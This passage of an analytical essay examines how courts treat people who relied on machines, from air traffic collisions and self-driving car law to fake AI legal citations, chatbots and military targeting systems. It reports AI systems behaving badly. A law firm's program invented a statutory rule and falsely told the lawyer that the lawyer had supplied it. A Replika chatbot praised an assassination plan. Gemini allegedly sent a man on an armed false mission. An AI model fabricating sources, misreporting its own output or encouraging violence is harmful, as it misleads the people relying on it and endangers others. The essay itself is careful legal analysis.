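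A Swiss court convicted three managers over the Überlingen collision. Their employer, the Swiss company Skyguide, was controlling that part of German airspace and had left one controller on duty while a colleague took a break. A bereaved father later killed the controller who had been on duty. Prosecutors charged eight other employees, and in September 2007 the court convicted four of them of negligent manslaughter, including the three managers, who received suspended sentences of a year. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) reports that the judge faulted the managers for leaving just one controller in charge. The managers had blamed the controllers. According to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*, the judge answered that none of them could use the excuse that somebody else might have prevented the disaster. The Independent reported that the court acquitted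 the colleague who had been on the break.

### The person in the driver's seat

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with cars whose occupants are supposed to leave the driving to the machine, unlike pilots, who act on the machine's command. Ministers may authorise a car only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road in order to step in. This excludes driver assistance, which requires constant supervision. Courts have convicted drivers who stopped paying attention while using it.

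The central rules are in Part 2 of the act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*. Section 46 defines the "user-in-charge" as someone who is in an authorised car and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it because an authorised self-driving feature is on. Under section 47, that person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, such as speeding or failing to signal.

The immunity can continue after the automated driving ends. Suppose the car pulls out in front of a lorry and the user grabs the wheel a second before the crash. The user is still protected unless their driving after taking over falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

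This protection does not cover the user's own condition or qualifications. Section 49 treats the user as the driver for other purposes, so a drunk or unlicensed person cannot use the car's good driving as a defence. The act also makes it an offence to switch on the feature when a careful user would have seen that the car was in a dangerous state.

The most important of the exceptions in section 48 concerns the "transition demand", the car's call for the user to take over within a set period. If the user has not done so when the period ends, the immunity ends too. A user who sleeps through the alarm while the car slows to a halt on a motorway, as its designers intended, could be guilty of stopping there. But the car must also deal safely with a user who fails to respond, so the user keeps the immunity if the car swerves into a barrier instead.

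Users also lose protection if they tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to, or know that someone else has done so. They are still liable for unpaid tolls, and for illegal parking if they choose to leave the car.

Section 50 lets ministers adapt older traffic laws to fit the user-in-charge. Under section 51, a defendant who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no transition period had run out. If they say that the car failed to handle an expired demand safely, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Much of the evidence will be in the car's records, so the protection may depend on whether users can get them. The act lets ministers require companies to collect and share data, but leaves the details to later regulations.

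Section 51 also protects a user who could not reasonably have known that the government had withdrawn the car's authorisation. Palmer, the Australian lobster fisherman who relied on an incomplete set of official rules, had no such protection.

### What the company answers for

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer. This company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. It has general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal, and it will be listed in a public register.

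If the car does something that would be an offence if a person were in control, the act calls it a "traffic infraction". In deciding whether one has occurred, the regulator assumes that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind. It can then order the company to fix the problem, compensate road users or pay a penalty, and it can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. No court will convict the company of careless driving, so *Implementing the umbrella scheme for AVs on public roads* (Wright, Argo and Machin, 2025) is a little misleading when it describes the company as primarily responsible for the driving offences.

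This removes the need to prove a guilty mind, which was difficult with the analyst's 200 approvals. It also removes some criminal liability. If a car drives badly and kills a cyclist, but its maker has been honest and careful, the maker may pay a large penalty and possibly nobody will have committed a crime.

A company is still criminally liable if it gives false safety information or withholds information it must provide. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or fourteen if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. Senior managers who consented to the underlying offence can also be guilty. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions.

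### When the immunity will start

Nobody can use the immunity yet. The official text, up to date to 12 June 2026, still marks sections 46 to 51 as prospective. Ministers cannot authorise any car under the act until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that a consultation on the draft statement ran from 17 June to 9 September 2026. By late July the government had not responded to the evidence it had gathered on the wider framework, including transition demands. It aims to implement the act in 2027.

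Some other provisions, on tampering and unsuitable software, took effect on 1 January 2026, and a permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses followed on 15 May. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car as "self-driving" unless it is officially listed or authorised as such.

### Why obedience is reasonable here

Both regimes cover systems with a narrow task. The collision avoidance system chooses only between vertical manoeuvres, and each self-driving feature is authorised only for stated places and circumstances. Each system can therefore be tested on the job it will do. ICAO could cite monitoring of many real encounters, and the British safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

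People cannot exercise useful judgment at the critical moment under either regime. The 747's captain had to weigh six considerations in a few seconds, without knowing that the DC-10 was descending. A person reading a newspaper in a self-driving car knows even less about the lorry ahead. In both cases the task itself causes the shortage of time. By contrast, a manager who gives an analyst half a minute to approve each target creates the shortage and could allow more time.

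Someone also takes responsibility before anything goes wrong. The British act assigns it more clearly, to a named company that must be able to pay. In aviation the duty is more spread out. ICAO sets the procedures, states put them into national rules, and airlines train and test their crews. The Überlingen collision showed that when those bodies disagree, a Tupolev pilot could follow the official procedure perfectly and still fly into another aircraft.

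Both regimes also state when the protection or duty ends. A pilot must not follow a command that would endanger the aircraft, and ground proximity warnings take precedence over the collision system. A car's user must take over when the car demands it, and loses the excuse by failing to do so. This demand is the only order the car gives its user.

In both regimes the machine's output has legal force only because of public rules, which somebody debated, published and can amend.

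### Will people stop paying attention?

One objection to this immunity is that people who cannot be blamed will become careless. A driver who risks prison for a crash has a reason to watch the road, and immunity removes that reason.

The reply is that the British scheme gives users immunity only in cars that pass the self-driving test, and a car that is safe only when its user is alert fails that test. Threatening users with punishment would add little safety while the car drives itself, and it might make people blame them for the manufacturer's mistakes. The manufacturer, which can change the software, still has a strong financial reason to be careful.

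The objection is stronger when the car hands control back to the driver. Someone who has been reading for an hour must notice the alarm, understand the traffic and take control, and they cannot do this instantly, even if they fear losing immunity. The act therefore requires a demand that users can perceive, including users with disabilities, and enough time to prepare. How much time they need is an empirical question. Wright and colleagues mention a government study in which 97 people in driving simulators had to regain awareness after automated driving. If realistic periods prove too short, a longer period or a better car would be a fairer remedy than a harsher penalty.

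Pilots could also become complacent, and the exception for dangerous commands still requires them to think. But the near miss counts against relying on their independent judgment. The captain was paying close attention, and what he noticed gave him reasons to do the wrong thing.

Punishment can also make it harder to learn from mistakes. FlightGlobal reported that the international federation of air traffic controllers condemned the Japanese convictions, partly because using accident investigations as evidence in court discourages people from cooperating with them. Judge Koji Miyakawa, who voted to convict, thought that exempting such mistakes from punishment would offend the public's common sense. He may be right about public opinion, but that does not rebut the federation's safety argument.

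### Where the conditions are missing

Most of the AI uses in the earlier examples do not meet these conditions. A detective with a face match usually has hours or days to check where the suspect was. The match covers only the narrow question of whether two faces look alike, while the decision to arrest depends on much more. No rule requires the detective to obey the software, and no named company has agreed to take responsibility for the arrest.

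The case for requiring people to follow the machine is weaker for targeting tools, because their task depends on context and, as Bo warned, test results may not carry over to a new battlefield. An army could make a body responsible for the tool's errors, but it would still lack evidence that the tool works. The case is stronger for some defences against incoming missiles, because the task is narrow and the operator may have only seconds to act, but someone would still have to prove that the system can distinguish a missile from an airliner.

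A program that calculates drug doses could meet more of the conditions. A hospital can test it for one drug and one group of patients, and state when nurses must ignore it. But a nurse often has time to question a strange dose, so there is less reason to require immediate obedience. A general-purpose chatbot fails at the first step because nobody can test it for every question a benefits clerk might ask. Its maker also seldom agrees to take responsibility for the clerk's decision.

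## Court cases about people who relied on a machine

Outside aviation and self-driving cars, the law seldom requires people to follow a machine. Courts therefore judge people who followed one under the ordinary rules on negligence, manslaughter, police powers and professional conduct. Few defendants have argued outright that a computer's instruction excused them. More often they say they honestly trusted the output, and the court asks what a careful person in the same job would have done to check it.

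### Overdoses in Panama and France

In 2000, Panama's National Oncology Institute was treating more than 100 patients a day with a single radiotherapy machine. Three medical physicists used planning software from Multidata, a company in St. Louis, to calculate how long each treatment should last. Metal blocks shielded healthy tissue from the beam. According to the manual, users should enter the blocks one at a time, up to four, but some of the doctors wanted to use five.

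Borrás (2006), in *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*, describes how the physicists got around the limit. They traced all the blocks as a single shape with an outer and an inner outline. If they traced the two outlines in opposite directions, the treatment time came out about right. If they traced both in the same direction, the program doubled the time and gave no warning. It even drew a diagram that seemed to confirm the shape. Olivia Saldaña, one of the physicists, recalled thinking that she was "home free", according to McCormick (2004), in *Can Software Kill?*

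The first patient to die had received a radiation dose of 94 gray instead of the prescribed 40. The institute's physicists eventually identified 28 patients who had received overdoses. By September 2005, 23 of them had died, at least 18 from the effects of radiation.

The physicists could have caught the error by recalculating the doses by hand from published tables, as investigators later did, or by measuring the dose in water before treating anyone. The manual made users responsible for such checks, and McCormick reports that the physicists admitted they had not always done them. But the institute had no quality assurance for its software, and nobody had to report a change in how they entered data. The doctors examined patients at a different site from the machine, and the doctor who saw a patient there was usually not the one who had prescribed the treatment.

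Prosecutors charged all three physicists with second-degree murder. In November 2004 the court convicted Saldaña and a colleague of involuntary manslaughter and acquitted the third. The trade magazine Baseline reports that the judges based the convictions on "imprudence" in the calculations. Both received four years in prison and, according to Borrás, a seven-year ban from their profession. They appealed.

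The physicists honestly believed the treatment times were correct, but on a charge of carelessness, a mistake excuses someone only if it is also reasonable. They had departed from the manual's instructions, which is when checking matters most, so the verdict is defensible on that point.

It is less clear that the physicists deserved so much of the blame. The US Food and Drug Administration found that the software mishandled certain types of blocks, and in 2003 an injunction stopped Multidata from making and distributing radiotherapy devices in the United States. The company denied fault and said the program had calculated correctly from what the physicists entered. Independent experts told McCormick that software of this kind should pause or shut down when a user asks it to do something it was not programmed to do.

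French judges convicted more senior people over a larger disaster at a hospital in Épinal. AuntMinnieEurope's *French court convicts doctors in radiation overdose case* (2013) describes two errors. Badly calibrated machines gave at least 24 prostate cancer patients about 20% too much radiation. Over several years, staff also left the radiation from imaging scans out of the total, which gave another 424 patients overdoses of 8% to 10%. At least 12 people died.

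Joshua Anah admitted negligence in calibrating the machines and failing to train the technicians properly. The court convicted him and two cancer physicians of manslaughter. It sentenced each of them to 18 months in prison plus a suspended term, and banned the two physicians from practising medicine for life. The person who calibrates a machine can check far more than a technician who trusts it and has not been trained to recognise a wrong calibration.

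The court also convicted Anah of destroying evidence and the physicians of failing to help people in danger. An honest mistake about a machine does not excuse offenses like these, because the offenses concern what people do once they know something is wrong.

### Drivers who were supposed to be watching

Rafaela Vasquez was an Uber safety driver, behind the wheel of a self-driving test car. One night in March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and that system gave no alert until a fraction of a second before the collision.

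Vasquez therefore received no instruction and relied on the machine's silence. To check it, she only had to look at the road, which was her job. Police said she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and had been looking at work messages on another device.

The safety board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they saw no basis for charging the company, and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Because of the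 plea, no court had to decide whether it was fair to expect one person to stay alert for hours in a car that almost never needed them to intervene.

A Florida jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo using Autopilot, a driver assistance feature that requires constant supervision. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and struck a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

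McGee said he had believed the car would brake for an obstacle. Tesla blamed him alone, because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family said Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much and had let them use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

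The jury evidently thought McGee still had a duty to watch the road even though he trusted the car, but it also held Tesla partly responsible for the crash. A criminal court could not have split the blame this way, because it has to find each defendant guilty or not guilty. If Vasquez had gone to trial for homicide, Uber's failures could have helped her only if they led the jury to find that her own conduct was not negligent enough for a conviction, or if they reduced her sentence.

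### A misread digit

Late one evening in March 2009, a camera on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 as a 7 on the number plate of Denise Green's Lexus and matched it to a stolen vehicle. The photograph was too dark for the officers in the car to read the plate, so they radioed a description of the Lexus and asked a dispatcher to look up the number the camera had read. The dispatcher confirmed that the plate with that number was stolen, but it belonged to a grey GMC truck.

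Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard the exchange and saw the Lexus. He followed it and waited behind it at a red light, but did not check its plate against the number given over the radio. Officers then stopped Green, pointed guns at her, made her kneel and handcuffed her before someone noticed the mistake. She sued for unreasonable seizure and excessive force.

The trial judge ruled for the police without a jury, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014). Department policy required officers to confirm a camera alert by looking at the plate, and the court held that a jury could find it unreasonable that Kim didn't do so when he had the chance. Kim said he assumed the officers in the camera car had already checked, but they never told him they had. The court also refused him qualified immunity at that stage. The city later settled, so no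 jury decided whether the stop was reasonable.

The dispatcher correctly confirmed that a plate with that number was stolen, but this did not establish that Green's car carried the plate. A second step in a procedure protects people only if it tests what the machine might have got wrong.

Facial recognition raises the same problem. The Kentucky judge who let Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit go ahead in November 2026 objected to an arrest based on an AI's "uncorroborated" conclusion. But some corroboration is weak. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched him to a blurry image from a shop's security camera and a security contractor picked him out of a set of photographs. The contractor had seen only the video, not the theft. Software that searches for lookalikes will tend to find one, so a witness who then picks out the lookalike may only be repeating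 the software's error. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that its officers would not arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up.

### Lawyers and cases that do not exist

Courts have the least sympathy for lawyers who cite cases that a chatbot invented. The leading English decision, the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), dealt with two sets of lawyers.

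Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a man seeking accommodation from a London council. She denied knowingly using AI and could not explain where the cases came from. The judges thought she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and then untruthfully denied it. Either would be contempt of court, which can lead to two years in prison. They referred her to her regulator instead of starting contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because her training and supervision needed investigating.

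In the second case, a man suing two banking companies for £89.4 million had used AI tools for legal research, and his solicitor had relied on the results without checking them. Of the 45 citations given to the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One of the fake decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge considering the papers.

The solicitor's honest trust protected him from contempt, the most serious consequence. A lawyer is in contempt only if he knows the material is false or lacks an honest belief that it is true, so negligence is not enough. The judges accepted that he had not realised the cases were fake. But they called his conduct "lamentable" and referred him to his regulator too, because professional rules require a lawyer to be competent as well as honest.

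The judges also said that a lawyer who uses AI for legal research has a duty to check the results against an authoritative source, such as an official database of judgments, before relying on them in professional work. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on somebody else's AI research. The judges said this is no different from a lawyer's responsibility when relying on the work of a trainee.

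A lawyer cannot plead obedience to a machine, because the machine, like a trainee, works under the lawyer. A soldier who pleads superior orders is claiming that someone of higher rank gave the order. A lawyer who files a machine's work unread has failed to supervise it.

A paralegal in the case did escape criticism by showing that she had followed instructions, though these came from a person, not an AI system. She had emailed the council to dismiss the fake citations as errors that the lawyers could easily explain. Her internal messages showed that the barrister had drafted the email and that her supervising solicitor had told her to send it. She had also asked the barrister several times for copies of the cases. The judges found that she was "not at fault in any way" and referred her supervisor to the regulator.

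### The program that asked to be checked

Another English case, the High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), provides an unusually detailed record of someone relying on a machine, because the law firm Pinsent Masons gave the judge 59 pages of chat transcripts. The case was a routine application to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to someone else because he was changing firms. Judge Mullen asked what power he had to release the practitioner from liability in some of those cases.

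A junior solicitor, whom the judgment calls Lawyer A, asked the firm's AI program the question, and it cited rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules. When Lawyer A asked for the exact wording, the program produced two sub-paragraphs and a warning to check them on the government's legislation website before relying on them. The real rule 12.37(5) is about who may apply for a transfer.

Ten days later, Lawyer A used the program to draft a letter to the court that quoted the invented rule. The supervising partner assumed the quotation was genuine and replied that the letter looked "good to go". A senior associate then gave it only a cursory review, because the partner had already approved it. Neither knew that Lawyer A had used AI.

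That afternoon Lawyer A asked about the wording again. The program tried to look up the rule, failed, and recommended checking it. When Lawyer A asked where the quotation had come from, the program wrongly replied that Lawyer A had supplied it. In its last message, at 2.42 p.m., the program suggested taking a few minutes to verify the text. Lawyer A sent the letter at 2.51, with the quotation marks removed and the false wording still in place.

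The judge looked up the rule and asked for an explanation. Lawyer A then used the program to write a second letter, which presented the invented text as a summary of several provisions. The judge could not accept this explanation. He wrote that if the firm had told him the truth and apologised, he might have only made sure that its clients did not have to pay for the mistake.

He acknowledged that all three lawyers had probably been under pressure, but wrote that "none of that excuses a failure to check the accuracy" of material for the court. He considered contempt proceedings against Lawyer A but decided they would be disproportionate. The transcripts suggested a serious lack of care rather than dishonesty, and Lawyer A had written to the program that "we don't want to mislead". The firm had already reported itself to the regulator, which could investigate further.

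The warnings make Lawyer A's case worse than that of someone whose machine gives only a confident answer. They protect the company that supplies such a program less than one might think. This program gave several sound warnings, but it also invented a rule, misdescribed other provisions and drafted the misleading explanation on request. A warning does not make an answer more accurate, and a user who sees similar warnings on every reply may stop reading them.

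### Why professionals get no excuse

Abhishek Kumar, a foreign lawyer registered in England, was facing disciplinary charges over a criminal conviction for illegally employing a client. In his defence he used AI-generated citations and quotations that turned out to be wrong. Rose (2026), in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*, reports that Kumar admitted using AI in a reply that was also drafted with AI and contained more false material. To excuse himself, he said he lacked the expertise to verify the output, that he was used to being supervised, and that the *Ayinde* ruling did not directly apply to him because he was not a solicitor.

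The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal rejected all this and struck him off in September 2026, saying that the misuse of AI would have been enough by itself. A regulated lawyer must meet the profession's standards, and someone who cannot check a legal argument should not submit it. Scottish Legal News reports that the European Court of Human Rights has also barred a Romanian lawyer from appearing before it for two years over AI-generated citations (*ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations*).

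The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, did not blame the software after citing non-existent authorities in two extradition cases. According to Legal Cheek (2026), it told the court that AI had probably produced them, but that the "operative cause was human error in the failure to verify" them. The judge accepted its apology because the errors had come to light before the hearing and had not affected the outcome. The Law Gazette reports that the service had to apologise again for giving the court an inaccurate account of who had spotted the mistake.

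The strictness seems fair for most of these lawyers. Their regulators had warned them about invented cases since 2023, checking that a case exists is free and takes minutes, and people pay lawyers to know whether it does. Courts also depend on lawyers to check. Judge Mullen pointed out that nobody opposes a routine application like the one in *Cork v Smith*, so there was no other side to catch the error.

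A better objection is that employers can make checking harder and then let their staff take the blame. The solicitors in the *Ayinde* case worked for an overstretched charity and relied on the barrister's expertise. The judges replied that the charity's shortage of money made professional standards more important. That is true for its clients, but it doesn't give its staff more time. The judges answered the objection better by saying that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical measures against the misuse of AI, and that courts would ask in future cases whether they had done so. This makes leaders responsible as well as the individual.

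Courts and tribunals are more lenient with people who don't have lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, reached 100 confirmed and suspected UK cases in October 2026. Of these, 64 involve people representing themselves and 18 involve lawyers. In one early case, a Mrs Harber cited nine fake decisions in her appeal against a tax penalty. She had not known that the public can read tribunal judgments free online. Kumar's similar plea of inexperience failed because his profession required him to know how to check.

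Judges can also find it hard to determine what a layperson knew. In a 2025 case about enforcing a Danish judgment, two people representing themselves relied on a summary of a nonexistent case. The judge "somewhat reluctantly" decided not to pursue them for contempt, because he did not think a court could be sure they knew it was fake.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount for trips already taken. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

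According to *A Word of Caution*, the law firm McMillan's account of the case, Air Canada described the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812. It is not clear whether the chatbot used AI or prepared replies.

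Moffatt could easily have discovered the mistake, because the chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Lawyers have a duty to verify what a chatbot tells them, but Moffatt was a customer, and the airline was responsible for describing its own policy correctly.

The ruling may also help an employee who relied on the company's software argue that the company should pay for the resulting damage. It would not give the employee a defense to a criminal charge, because the tribunal decided only who should compensate a customer.

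### Chatbots that encourage crimes

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied that this was "very wise".

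When Chail told the chatbot about his plan, it encouraged him but did not instruct him to act. He pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act and other charges, so the court never had to consider whether the chatbot excused him. The chatbot came up at sentencing, where psychiatrists described his loneliness, his depression and his belief that it was an angel he would join after death. In October 2023 the court sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in a secure hospital, and a further five years on licence. His mental illness affected the sentence but not the conviction, and the messages mattered mainly as evidence of that illness.

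A pending American case comes closer to a machine instructing a person. Peter Beck, a reporter for the newsletter Court Watch, writes that the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide in October 2025, is suing Google. The family alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini sent him, armed, to Miami's airport to intercept a truck that did not exist, and later told him to abort the "mission". Gavalas hurt nobody at the airport. Google says Gemini referred him to a crisis line several times. When Beck wrote, the judge had not ruled on Google's request to dismiss the suit.

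If someone in Gavalas's position had killed a driver, a defence of following orders would have failed, because a chatbot has no right to command anyone. The relevant defence would have been insanity, which in most places depends on whether a mental illness kept the defendant from understanding the act or knowing it was wrong. The chatbot's messages could help show how a delusion had developed, but the illness would be the excuse. A sane person who carried out the same instructions would be fully responsible and could at most ask for a lighter sentence.

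Much of the litigation concerns the companies rather than the people who used their systems. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes a 2025 ruling in Florida that allowed a mother to sue the maker of a chatbot app over her 14-year-old son's suicide, and a criminal investigation of OpenAI by the state's attorney general. Even if these proceedings establish that companies are liable, they will not settle what defense a user who commits a crime can raise, because both could be responsible, as McGee and Tesla were.

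### What courts ask, and which cases they see

Most of these cases depend on whether the person could have checked the output and whether checking it was their job. Kim and the solicitors could have checked, and it was their job to. Moffatt could have checked but did not have to. A verdict on someone whose job was to check, but who had no practical way to do so, would be much more informative, but none of the cases above is a clear example. Vasquez's case may come closest, if it is true that people cannot watch a reliable machine attentively for hours, but she pleaded guilty.

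Courts are less consistent about a third question, which is whether the deployer gave the person the time, training and information to check. In Épinal, the failure to train technicians was part of the case against a senior figure. In the Florida trial, Tesla had to pay a third of the compensation, plus large punitive damages, because of how it presented Autopilot. In *Cork v Smith*, the court gave little weight to pressure of work. Evidence about working conditions seems more likely to bring in another defendant, or to reduce a penalty, than to clear the person who relied on the machine.

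Reported cases are also a skewed sample. An invented citation is one of the easiest machine errors to catch, because the judge and the other side read the document and can look up the case. Even so, the Solicitors Regulation Authority received only 42 reports of potential AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator*. A benefits claimant whom a program wrongly rejects may never learn that software was involved. The errors that reach court are therefore likely to be ones that somebody could check, so expecting people to check a machine's output looks more reasonable in these cases than it may be elsewhere.

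Many disputes also end before anyone rules on the operator's conduct. San Francisco and Detroit settled, and the Kentucky judge decided only that Osorio's case could continue. When prosecutors don't charge an operator, there is no judgment, and the reason may be that they thought the person had an excuse, that they lacked evidence, or that nobody investigated. This matters most for soldiers and immigration officers, whose use of such systems rarely comes before a court.

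## Field reports from war and immigration enforcement

Most of what outsiders know about soldiers and immigration officers who act on a machine's output comes from journalists, campaign groups and anonymous officials. Some of these accounts describe an organization telling its staff to trust the system it had deployed. Staff who did so can say they were obeying a superior as well as a program.

### Twenty seconds per name

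In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who worked on targeting in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. They said a system called Lavender used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Commanders set the cut-off score, and in the first weeks of the war the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

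Officers did very little checking between the score and the bombing. For a suspected junior militant, an officer confirmed that the target was a man, sometimes just by listening to his voice, and approved the name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when the man entered his home, and the air force bombed the house, usually at night and sometimes after he had left again.

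About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that the system was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved it for general use. From then on, according to Abraham's sources, superiors in effect asked officers to treat Lavender's decision as an order, without requiring them to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the program had picked someone.

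The widely quoted error rate of 10% comes from this sample, which the army has not published. The sample measured affiliation with Hamas, and not everyone affiliated with Hamas is a fighter. One source said the people who trained the system had counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If so, civilians may have made up more than a tenth of the names.

Checking for a male voice could not correct that. It would identify a woman listed by mistake, since the armed groups have no female fighters, but not a male teacher or ambulance driver. Like the San Francisco dispatcher who looked up the number a camera had misread, the officers did not check for the most likely mistake.

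The Israeli army denies using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that army directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both sides could be partly right, because an army can have a careful directive and ignore it under pressure. Six officers' accounts cannot establish how common the 20-second review was, and outsiders cannot judge the motives of anonymous officers. But some of the six were describing their own conduct, which gave them little reason to make it sound worse. The army could settle much of the dispute by releasing its directives and the records of how long analysts spent on each name.

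The disagreement also affects who can plead an excuse. If the officers are right, they have a better claim to superior orders than almost any other operator, because their commander told them to accept a whole class of outputs. If the army is right, no such order existed and an analyst who approved a name after 20 seconds was breaking the rules, so the army's denial protects the institution at the expense of its junior staff.

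Even on the officers' account, the plea has problems. Like the analyst with 200 approvals, they knew roughly how often the system was wrong and could see that nobody was examining the evidence against each man. But they had heard that the army had tested the system, which makes it easier to believe they thought the order was lawful.

The officers should have been more worried by a different instruction, which, according to the sources, allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The army answers that it weighs the expected harm for each strike. An officer given such a fixed allowance could have seen that something was wrong without understanding Lavender.

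### The Gospel

A related Israeli system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Evidence about it depends less on leaks because the army has discussed it openly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and the machine produced 100 in a day. In late 2023 the army said that the system gives a human researcher a recommendation, and that the goal is a "complete match" between the recommendation and the researcher's own identification.

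A high rate of agreement may mean that the machine's recommendations are good, or that the researchers have stopped challenging them. The second explanation is plausible because one source told *+972* that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. The army has not published an error rate or a typical review time for the Gospel, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

The authority test gives a weaker result here than for Lavender, because a goal of complete agreement is not an order to agree. A researcher whose superiors count targets may still find it hard to tell the difference.

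Scharf and Bazzy use the Gaza war as their case study for treating such systems as a commander's "digital subordinates". No court has applied that theory to the war, and Israel has announced no prosecution of anyone for approving a name from Lavender or a building from the Gospel as a target.

### How a school became a target

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* puts the number of pupils present at about 260. A building should be easier to check than a person's loyalties, because anyone can look at it in a recent photograph.

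Sources disagree slightly about the number of deaths at the school. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives 156, including 120 children. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Keaten, 2026) reports that Iranian state media have said 168. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council counted at least 178 civilian deaths in Minab and a second strike in the city of Lamerd. It attributed 22 of these to Lamerd, which also leaves 156 for the school. These differences do not affect the legal questions.

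The fullest account of the cause comes from officials who took part in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry and spoke to Bloomberg. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises what they said about the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that the company Palantir built for the US military. The events ran roughly as follows:

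1. The site had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, builders had cut the school off from the base with walls and separate entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.
2. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes and recorded them, but in a system with no connection to the main database for targeting. That database still listed the site as a Guard facility.
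3. Before the war, staff fed the old record into Maven with other candidates. Maven returned the site as a recommended target for the first day.
4. None of the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm reviewed it. The team at Central Command, which ran the operation, had shrunk from ten people to one.
5. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school.

Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings that old intelligence needed re-verifying, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

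Nobody has reported how long reviewers spent on Minab. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. That average is weak evidence of how long each review took, because planners had prepared targets in advance and many people worked at once. But Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for further confirmation. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told Newsweek that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that targets are legitimate.

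### Was it the software's fault?

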